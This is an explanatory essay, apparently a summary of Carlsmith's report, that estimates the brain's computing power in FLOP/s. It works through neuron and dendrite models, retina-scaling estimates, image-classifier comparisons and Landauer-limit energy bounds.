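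Extra abilities of this sort may take little computation to model. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of Carlsmith's study, pointed out that a dendrite is a tree, with each signal entering at one place and travelling towards the cell body. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each nonlinear step, such as a threshold, takes ten. A point neuron, which has no dendrites, needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, or 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic subunits of 100 each, each subunit needs 110 FLOP, for a subtotal of 1,100. The cell body needs another 20 to add the ten results and apply its own nonlinear step, which brings the total to 1,120.

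The second neuron can do more interesting things with 11% more arithmetic. A tree can't have more of these subunits than inputs. At that limit, with 1,000 subunits of one input each, the neuron would need 12,010 FLOP, about twelve times as many as the point neuron.

This reasoning fails if signals don't stay on their own branches. If every subunit received every input, ten subunits would need 10,000 additions instead of 1,000. Spikes that travel backwards through the dendrites also complicate the reasoning, although the dendritic tree still limits how much one branch can affect another.

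A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes a model that updates every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts FLOPs only when a spike arrives. Suppose each of a neuron's 1,000 inputs delivers one spike per second. On average, one spike arrives every millisecond and takes one FLOP to process. If the model must also recalculate 100 dendritic subunits every millisecond, at ten FLOPs each, the dendrites take a thousand times as much computation as the spikes. For 10^11 neurons this comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, as much as running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. The tree shape of dendrites therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that modeling them adds little computation. Several of Carlsmith's experts expected a handful of subunits to be enough, and five would take only 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

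### A deep network to imitate one cell

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure is a paper by David Beniaguev and colleagues, posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2021. They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, fed random signals to its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. To do this accurately, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 units, which explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

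Carlsmith calculated how much computation the network requires. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps into 128 units, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take 3.4 million more of these pairs. Together, the layers perform about 9 million pairs of operations every millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Modeling 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times his upper figure for firing.

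Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a kind of synaptic receptor. They let current through only when neurotransmitter has arrived and the dendrite's voltage is already raised, and their effect lasts a long time. When Beniaguev's team removed the NMDA currents from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

A brain-sized model may need less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network would probably work, and called their result an upper bound. They also demanded very precise predictions, which a neuron's job may not require. And the size of the network needed to predict something is weak evidence of what that thing can do. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. The team suggested training a living layer 5 neuron to do something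 their network could do, such as recognise handwritten digits, as a direct test. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could manage it.

The network also needs less computation than the cell model it copies. In an early version of the paper, it ran about 2,000 times faster. Carlsmith used this speedup to guess, very loosely, that a whole brain of such detailed cells would take 10^24 FLOP/s. Researchers now use trained networks to speed up simulations of large circuits. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses work by Oláh and colleagues that replaces realistic model neurons with artificial networks for this purpose.

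The smaller model that Beniaguev's team expected arrived in 2023. Spieler and colleagues, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), matched the spikes of a detailed layer 5 cell at the same one-millisecond resolution with a few thousand adjustable numbers, where convolutional networks like Beniaguev's use millions. They did it by building in what they believed a neuron does. Their ELM neuron has a set of memory units that fade at different speeds. At each time step, a small network looks at the incoming signals *s* and the old memory *m*, and the neuron mixes its output with what it already remembers:

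new *m* = λ × old *m* + (1 − λ) × network(*s*, old *m*)

λ sets how fast a unit's old value decays. With one-millisecond steps, a unit with a time constant of 10 milliseconds keeps about 90% of its old value at each step, and one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds keeps 99%. A general-purpose network has to learn this slow decay from the data, and uses a lot of arithmetic to reproduce it.

In Beniaguev's network, each adjustable number takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. If the same is true of an ELM neuron with 5,000 adjustable numbers, it needs roughly 10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^11 such neurons need roughly 10^18 FLOP/s. This is ten times Carlsmith's upper figure for firing, but 2,000 times less than the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s estimated from the seven-layer network. So most of that estimate seems to reflect how poorly that type of network suits the task.

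Human cells may be harder to imitate than the rat cell in these studies. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares representative models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3. Networks imitated the human cell less accurately at every depth tried. The paper attributes this to human cells' larger, more branched dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. Lower accuracy at a fixed network size doesn't show how much larger the network would have to be, so we can't infer from this result how many times more arithmetic a human cell needs.

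None of these imitation studies shows that the complexity is useful. To build human-level AI, we need to know whether a network gets worse at its tasks when its neurons are simpler, and whether adding more simple neurons would make up for it. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) begins to address these questions with networks of ELM neurons, in which researchers can change how much each neuron is able to compute without changing how the neurons are connected. The benefit of a particular wiring pattern depended on how capable the individual neurons were, so it is risky to settle the wiring first and assume that any neuron model will work.

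### Glia, neuromodulators and other signals

Neurons also influence each other without using ordinary synapses, and other brain cells may take part too. Many of these signals affect behaviour. But an important signal can still add little to the computation a model needs, especially if it is slow or if one number can describe its effect on thousands of cells.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and a model without them would miss a lot of what brains do. Many spread by diffusion, sometimes over hundreds of micrometres, and act on receptors whose effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Neuropeptides, one large family, are also released sparingly. Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimated that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet, and they described peptides as "public announcements" from one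 population of cells to another. A model could probably update such a signal a few times a second for a whole region, which would take almost no computation.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are harder to dismiss. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that in zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's efforts are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. Some astrocyte responses follow neural activity within about 120 milliseconds, and astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse, although much of their signalling takes seconds. There are about as many glia as neurons, so if modelling each one took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including them would only double the computation needed for neurons. But one human astrocyte may be in contact with two million synapses, so that assumption is doubtful.

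The energy use of non-neuronal cells suggests that they play a smaller role. Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimated that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that the brain would do most of its information processing in cells that get so little energy. As with learning, though, low energy use is only weak evidence that little computing power is needed.

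Gap junctions let ions flow directly from one cell into another. They pass signals between two particular cells in a fraction of a millisecond, and do so continuously rather than only when a cell spikes. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a model can treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each would then take as much computation as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. Gap junctions are thought to be much rarer than chemical synapses, but unless they were at least about a thousand times rarer, they would account for most of the computation in a model that uses one FLOP per spike. If there were one for every 100 of 10^15 synapses, they would add 10^16 FLOP/s, which would matter at the low end of Carlsmith's range and be negligible at the high end.

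Active neurons also create weak electric fields that can affect their neighbours. In one experiment the fields shifted a cell's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. Other activity in a living brain may mask an effect that small. If the effect did matter, simulating the field could take a lot of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest dividing the brain into small cubes. With sides of 10 micrometres there would be 1.4 × 10^12 cubes (they print 10^18 by mistake), and ten FLOP per cube every millisecond would add 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

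Carlsmith concludes that these signals together add little to the total. He bases this mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and admits that the impression could reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of their instruments.

### Adding it up

In the mechanistic method, signals at synapses and firing each take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, learning takes no more than either, and the other signals take a negligible amount. The three main terms add up to 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^13 to 10^17.

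The three terms match because of how he chose them. He began with one FLOP per spike through a synapse, allowed up to a hundred times more, and then checked which models of firing and learning would fit inside that margin. The match is therefore not three separate pieces of evidence for the same answer.

Expert opinion gives the range some support. Several of the neuroscientists he consulted expected models simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be adequate, and others were agnostic or leaned towards higher figures. The models neuroscientists use in their daily work are weaker evidence, because a researcher may pick a simple model that is easier to understand and fit to data while believing that a machine with a brain's abilities would need a more complicated one.

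### Why the range may be too high

Individual neurons may be the wrong unit to count, because they are noisy and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A digital computer doesn't have this noise, so it might store the ten variables instead of simulating thousands of cells. Carlsmith says he would investigate this idea first if he had more time. But animals in experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and a richer task might require more variables.

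The mechanistic method can greatly overestimate computing power. Suppose someone who didn't understand an Nvidia V100 chip tried to estimate its computing power by counting parts. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at 10^9 clock cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual limit of about 10^14 FLOP/s.

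Something similar happened when programmers simulated the MOS 6502, the simple processor from the *Donkey Kong* example, transistor by transistor. Their computer ran at about a billion cycles a second, but the simulated chip ran at about a thousand, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's cycles.

The V100 example does not justify dividing the brain estimate by 200,000. The V100 estimate is too high because each multiplication uses a great many transistors, and an engineer who knew this would count the multiplying circuits instead. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a multiplying circuit. The example also depends on choosing parts whose behaviour is enough to reproduce what the chip does. A brain model at the wrong level might leave out something essential and fail at every task, and then its FLOP/s figure would be too low.

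Leaving out parts of the brain would reduce the estimate only modestly. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual difficulties. But it has only about 10% of the brain's mass and perhaps a small share of its synapses, so omitting it may remove much less than 80% of the computation. Even an 80% cut would lower the estimate by only a factor of five. People without a cerebellum also often have trouble with movement, so a machine that had to match human skill at calligraphy or surgery would probably need to do whatever the cerebellum does.

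### Why it may be too low

The estimate is lower because it counts computation at synapses only when spikes arrive and assumes that updating the model every millisecond is often enough. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, and updating a whole brain every 10 microseconds would take 100 times as much computation as updating it every millisecond. But these neurons have an unusual job, since the owl locates sounds by tiny differences in when they reach each ear, and there may be few others like them.

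Digital arithmetic may also be badly suited to some of what neurons do. An analogue circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, while a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. The brain could rely on similar physical processes that are easy for it to carry out but take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter argues that we should expect evolution to produce complexity, because it tends to add mechanisms instead of simplifying them. Two of Carlsmith's other experts drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that early neurons did simple things, that human neurons look much like them, and that evolution probably got its results by recombining simple parts.

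The possible reasons a model might need extra computation aren't independent, so their number makes it less likely than it may seem that at least one is real. If the chemistry inside synapses turns out to be too complicated to summarise, the same is more likely to be true of dendrites, and if one of them simplifies well, the other probably does too. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate stronger overall. He also observes that much of the disagreement among experts comes from where they start. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for proof that anything can be left out. Neither kind of proof exists for most of the brain because, as the neuroscientist Eve Marder told him, researchers can't tell which details of a circuit matter until they know what the circuit is doing.

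In 2025 it was still unclear how much biological detail a model of the brain needs. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that year that the importance of gap junctions, glia, neuromodulators and particular proteins, among other features, was poorly understood. They proposed to settle the question first in roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would collect data on wiring, activity and molecular details from the same animal, build an emulation, and find out which of those details it needs.

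## Scaling up from the retina and other parts that machines can imitate

The functional method gets around the question of biological detail. It starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales the machine's computing up to the whole brain:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the machine ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

For example, if a program that uses 10^10 FLOP/s does the job of 1% of the brain, scaling up gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This method requires researchers to define the job and estimate how much of the brain does it. They don't have to decide whether to model dendrites or glia, because the job already includes whatever those contribute.

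### Moravec's estimate

The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew how much computing similar work took in robots. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes about 100 million retinal neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through bipolar cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. He treated each axon as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

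10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second. That is only 1,000 per neuron, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate instead assumes efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

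Two of the inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith reports that Moravec knew people notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second, and using a rate of 50 a second instead of 10 would raise the total fivefold. The retina's weight matters more. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4. With the higher figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and the total falls to 4 × 10^12.

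Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons. According to his history of his forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), this gave him 10^13 in the mid-1980s. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by his 1998 neuron counts, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, would have given only 10^12.

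*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) also uses chess to check the estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs took about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue as equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, and took the two players' similar skill as support for his estimate.

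The check is weak because no independent evidence supports the assumption that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. Moravec himself rated people at less than one instruction per second for general calculation, an efficiency below one part in 10^14. If brains can be that inefficient at arithmetic, Kasparov's efficiency at chess could as easily have been a thousandth, and Deep Blue's speed would then imply 3 × 10^15 instructions per second for the brain.

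### Sandberg's objections

Sandberg criticised the estimate in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), ten years before he and Bostrom wrote their report on brain emulation. He argued that the retina is highly optimised and rather uniform tissue, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. The retina also has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

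He also rejected volume as a measure, because different tissues have different structures and constraints. He preferred to count neurons, and put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. From this he concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. By his ratio it would instead be too large, because replacing 100,000 with a smaller factor lowers the total to between 10^12 and 10^13.

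Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing machine equivalent. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice as large, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. The retina might be unusually dense in computation, because vision is so important and the tissue has to be thin enough to let light through, in which case his estimate was too high. But brain tissue that doesn't have to be thin might have evolved to do more computation per unit of volume, which would make his estimate too low.

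Sandberg's own estimate was 10^16 signals per second between groups of cortical neurons. Moravec replied that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

Some retina specialists are comfortable with scaling up. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is no simpler than other circuits and has perhaps a hundred cell types. But the retina seems to change less with experience than the rest of the brain, and it has fewer connections and less feedback. Carlsmith considers the difference in learning especially important.

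### Predicting the retina's spikes

Moravec thought his approach would cover every relevant mechanism unless the retina did something nobody yet suspected. Researchers have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. In *The Standard Model of the Retina*, Meister (2025) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell. Some fire when an object moves differently from its background, and others fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for delays in the retina's processing.

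A stricter test is to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send to the brain. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every point of an image, are good at this. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports predictions nearly as accurate as a cell's variability allows.

Carlsmith calculated how much computing two such models need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions had a correlation of just over 0.7 with the real responses, close to the maximum of about 0.8 that the cells' own variability allows. Predicting one cell for one second takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, but almost all of that arithmetic is in the early layers, which many cells can share. Predicting 2,500 cells therefore takes only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about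 10^7 per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

This figure depends heavily on how many cells share the computation. The experiments usually recorded 5 to 15 cells at a time. With that many cells sharing, each requires about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and the whole retina would require 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate cells with a two-layer recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back in at each step. The network captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It takes about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how the computation grows with more cells, so he assumed a separate network for each cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

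He then scaled all three retina estimates up to the brain.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (10^9) | From Maheswaranathan (10^13) | From Batty (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
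| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The choice of what to scale by changes the estimate of the brain's computing power by up to a factor of 1,000, and the choice of retina model changes it by up to a factor of 100,000. The highest estimates come from scaling by synapses, which relies on Sarpeshkar's count of a billion synapses in the retina. Carlsmith couldn't find the source of that count.

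### Why the spikes cost so much more

Moravec's method works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each ganglion cell, and Batty's network uses about 100,000 times as many operations. A factor of 120 comes from the update rate, since the network updates about 1,200 times a second and Moravec assumed ten images a second. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the arithmetic in each update, which is about 10^5 FLOP compared with Moravec's 100 instructions.

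A robot needs to detect movement on its left, and ten reports a second may be enough. A network that predicts spikes must also reproduce their timing and any quirks of the cell that the rest of the brain ignores. Nobody knows how much of this detail the brain uses, but Meister's figures suggest that it may discard most of it. Light-sensitive cells can take in about 10^9 bits a second, while perception extracts about 10 bits a second.

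The networks also probably use more computation than they need. Maheswaranathan's network takes in an image of at most 50 by 50 points and uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes in about 150,000 values and can name the objects in ten pictures a second using half as many FLOP/s. It must do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and it does much that the retina doesn't. The retina researchers were trying to predict spikes accurately and had no particular reason to keep their networks small.

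But Moravec's 10^9 leaves out most of what the 40 types of ganglion cell do. Sarpeshkar assumed one multiplication per retinal synapse about 12 times a second and got at least 10^10. The computing needed for everything useful that the retina does probably lies in the very wide gap between Moravec's figure and the networks'.

### Newer models of the retina

Meister argues that a simple model explains most of what the retina does. Each bipolar cell adds up the recent light around its position, giving some points positive weights and others negative ones. A ganglion cell then adds up the bipolar cells' outputs:

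ganglion signal = sum of (weight × N(bipolar signal))

N is usually a rule that passes positive signals and blocks negative ones. Suppose a pattern shifts so that one bipolar cell's signal is +3 and another's is −3. Without N the signals would cancel, but with N the ganglion cell receives +3 and fires, even though the total amount of light hasn't changed. Some ganglion cells in cats behave this way. The model treats cells as points with no dendrites. Meister says this works for most phenomena of interest, although one type of retinal cell seems to compute separately in each part of its dendrites.

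A model like this may need less arithmetic than the networks, depending on how the programmer writes it. Suppose 50 bipolar cells feed each ganglion cell, each bipolar cell weighs 100 points of light at 40 recent moments, and the model updates 100 times a second. Repeating the whole calculation at every update takes 4 × 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, more than the 10^7 for the Maheswaranathan network. If each bipolar cell instead sums its 100 points once per moment and stores the result, it weighs only 40 stored sums at each update, and the total falls to 1.4 × 10^6 FLOP/s. A million ganglion cells would then need about 10^12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the network's figure. These sizes are invented, but they show that programming choices alone can change the estimate by a factor of about 30.

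Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, are less satisfied with simple models. Two layers of processing work well for still photographs flashed onto the retina, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three. The models have grown more complex as the images have become more realistic, but they may still fail on images unlike those they were trained on. The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because Meister is asking which circuit explains a known effect, while Virgili and Marre want to predict responses to anything an animal might see.

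A more accurate network can also need more computing to run. Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, let the first layer multiply pairs of nearby points as well as add them. On the salamander data, this raised the correlation of the Maheswaranathan design from 0.72 to 0.75, close to the ceiling of 0.80. In an older and simpler network, the same change halved the training data needed for a given accuracy. But a filter that covers 100 values has 101 adjustable numbers in the ordinary form and 5,151 once it includes every pair, so the layer takes far more arithmetic unless the designer shrinks something else.

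### Hearing, movement and language

Kurzweil made two estimates of this type in his 2005 book. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built working models of parts of the human auditory system and estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations a second. Kurzweil attributed this task to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

His other estimate began with a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which took about 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron. Scaled up to the brain's 10^11 neurons, this comes to 10^15 calculations a second. The approach is close to the mechanistic method, since it depends on the computation needed to simulate each neuron. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with few synapses, so the figure per neuron may be too low for the cortex.

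Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. Carlsmith lists two of his examples. DeepSpeech2 transcribes speech about as accurately as a person and needs 10^9 FLOP/s. If the brain devotes at least 0.1% of its activity to the same task, the whole brain's equivalent is at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If translation takes 1% of the brain's activity, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, 100 times the translation estimate, would probably exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

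The shares are the weak part of every calculation here except the one from the cerebellum. A person who listens to a sentence also understands it, recognises the speaker and thinks of a reply, and no one can measure how much of the brain's activity goes to transcription alone. If the true share were 0.01%, the estimate from DeepSpeech2 would be 10^13 instead of 10^12.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

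Carlsmith tried a similar comparison with the visual cortex, where there is some evidence that machines and brains do related things. Some units in image classifiers respond to edges, colours and curves, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. Researchers have used such networks to design images that push the activity of chosen neurons in a monkey's visual cortex beyond its natural range.

EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. When allowed five labels per image, it includes the right one about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does. People can recognise about ten images a second, so Carlsmith estimated that the model would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with that. He admits that he made up the other two numbers he needed, which were the share of the visual cortex that does this task and the extra computing a classifier would need to be fully as good as a person.

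| Case | Share of visual cortex doing the task | Share of whole brain | Extra computing for human level | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

It takes rather extreme assumptions to get well above 10^17, and Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. But the estimate also depends on which task is chosen for the comparison. EfficientDet-D7, which also finds where each object is, needs 300 times as much computing per image as EfficientNet-B2, and a person looking at a picture identifies and locates objects at the same time.

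The visual cortex also does a lot besides classifying images. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, respond to the animal's own movements as well as to what it sees. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys. The image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of these neurons, and in that half it explained about 28% on average. Carlsmith compares estimating how much of the visual cortex's work an image classifier does to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that such a question has an answer, even one as cautious as "at least a millionth".

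Recent models of the visual cortex are much smaller. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) predicted over 70% of the variation in the responses of mouse V1 neurons with only two convolutional layers, and similar simplifications worked for monkeys. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) questioned whether models of V4, an area of the monkey visual cortex that responds to features such as colours and curves, need millions of parameters (adjustable numbers). They also greatly shrank their models of V1 and of a later area that helps recognise objects.

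As with Beniaguev's imitation of a single cell, a much smaller network turned out to be enough. But imitating a whole area wouldn't necessarily take less computing. Du's team got their smallest models by fitting a separate one to each neuron, which gives up some of the sharing that let the Maheswaranathan network use so little computing per cell. Two thousand small models can easily need more arithmetic than one large network that predicts two thousand neurons.

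### What counts as human level

The other made-up number in Carlsmith's calculation, the extra computing needed to reach human level, is no easier to estimate. The standard test for image classifiers has 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, including particular things such as their own mug. When Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested object recognisers on a new set of real-world photographs, performance fell by 40 to 45% compared with other tests. A later model recovered much of that loss but needed about 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. In Geirhos and colleagues (2018), however, networks correctly named more undistorted pictures than people who saw each one for a fifth of a second.

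The method is also biased towards low estimates, because it can use only tasks that machines already do, and engineers tend to succeed first at those that need the least computing. Large language models now do many more kinds of task, but this makes it even harder to say which part of the brain to compare them with. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than counting signals at synapses, even though it starts from machines that work.

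## Limits set by energy, communication and memory, and how the methods compare

Counting synapses and scaling up from the retina both depend on guesses about what parts of the brain do. The limit method instead starts from the brain's power consumption. Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of computing step, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform only a limited number of these steps each second.

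That step is erasing a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the computer and its surroundings, taken together, to end up with fewer possible states, so the computer has to release heat, which gives the surroundings more. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

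energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), experimenters verified the limit in 2012 and demonstrated a quantum version in 2018.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives Carlsmith's ceiling of 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. This ceiling is generous because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes on housekeeping rather than signalling.

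Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives 1.6 × 10^22 because he puts the minimum at only 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of ln 2, since that substitution in the formula produces his minimum. Correcting it lowers his result by a factor of 2.3.

### From erased bits to FLOP

An ordinary FLOP erases information because two numbers go in and only one comes out. If the sum is 81, the inputs could have been 58 and 23, or 60 and 21. With 8-bit numbers, a FLOP erases at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second allow at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

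The steps in between can erase more bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives N log N bits as the realistic number erased for N-bit numbers, or 24 bits for 8-bit ones if the logarithm is to base 2. That lowers the ceiling to 3 × 10^20. Carlsmith cites a study of digital multipliers in which the most efficient design erased 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would put the ceiling at about 10^19.

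These ceilings apply to a computer that does ordinary FLOPs on 20 watts, and the brain may not work that way. Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains no more than 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if it is steel, we can infer almost nothing from the mortar about how many bricks would replace it.

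This matters because of reversible computing. A computer can avoid erasing anything if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. For example, if it adds 23 and 58 and stores 81 together with 58, it loses nothing, because subtracting 58 from 81 recovers 23. In theory any computation can work like this, though it needs modestly more memory and time. A reversible brain could therefore erase very few bits while doing work that takes a great many FLOPs to copy.

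Two physicists Carlsmith consulted expected the brain to erase a lot of information. Jess Riedel gave the example of dodging a rock, when trillions of photons reach the eye and the brain has to reduce that input to a choice between left and right. Jared Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in most computing systems. Christiano was less willing to treat erasure as the default. He said brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had found useful ones.

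### How far neurons are from the limit

The heat that neurons give off is better evidence. A cortical spike uses about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, each of which releases about 25 kT of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. The spike therefore uses about 6 × 10^10 kT, roughly 90 billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

Sandberg finds a similar gap using a different method. In one simple network model, each spike erases about one bit of information about the network's earlier state. At 10^11 spikes per second, erasing those bits at Landauer's minimum would take 3 × 10^-10 watts, 11 orders of magnitude less than the brain uses.

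Neurons are large and warm, they need big signals to overcome noise, and they rely on diffusion, which can't be reversed without spending energy. Reversible hardware would have to avoid nearly all of these features. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thinks such hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. He also told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible, and that we don't know enough to rule this out. Some biological processes are efficient; for example, the machinery that cells use to build proteins is within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit.

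The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second, so if one FLOP's worth of useful work takes at least one molecule, this gives a separate ceiling of about 10^20 FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that it takes at least ten, which lowers the ceiling to 2 × 10^19. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument the most persuasive, though he acknowledges that it hardly uses Landauer's principle.

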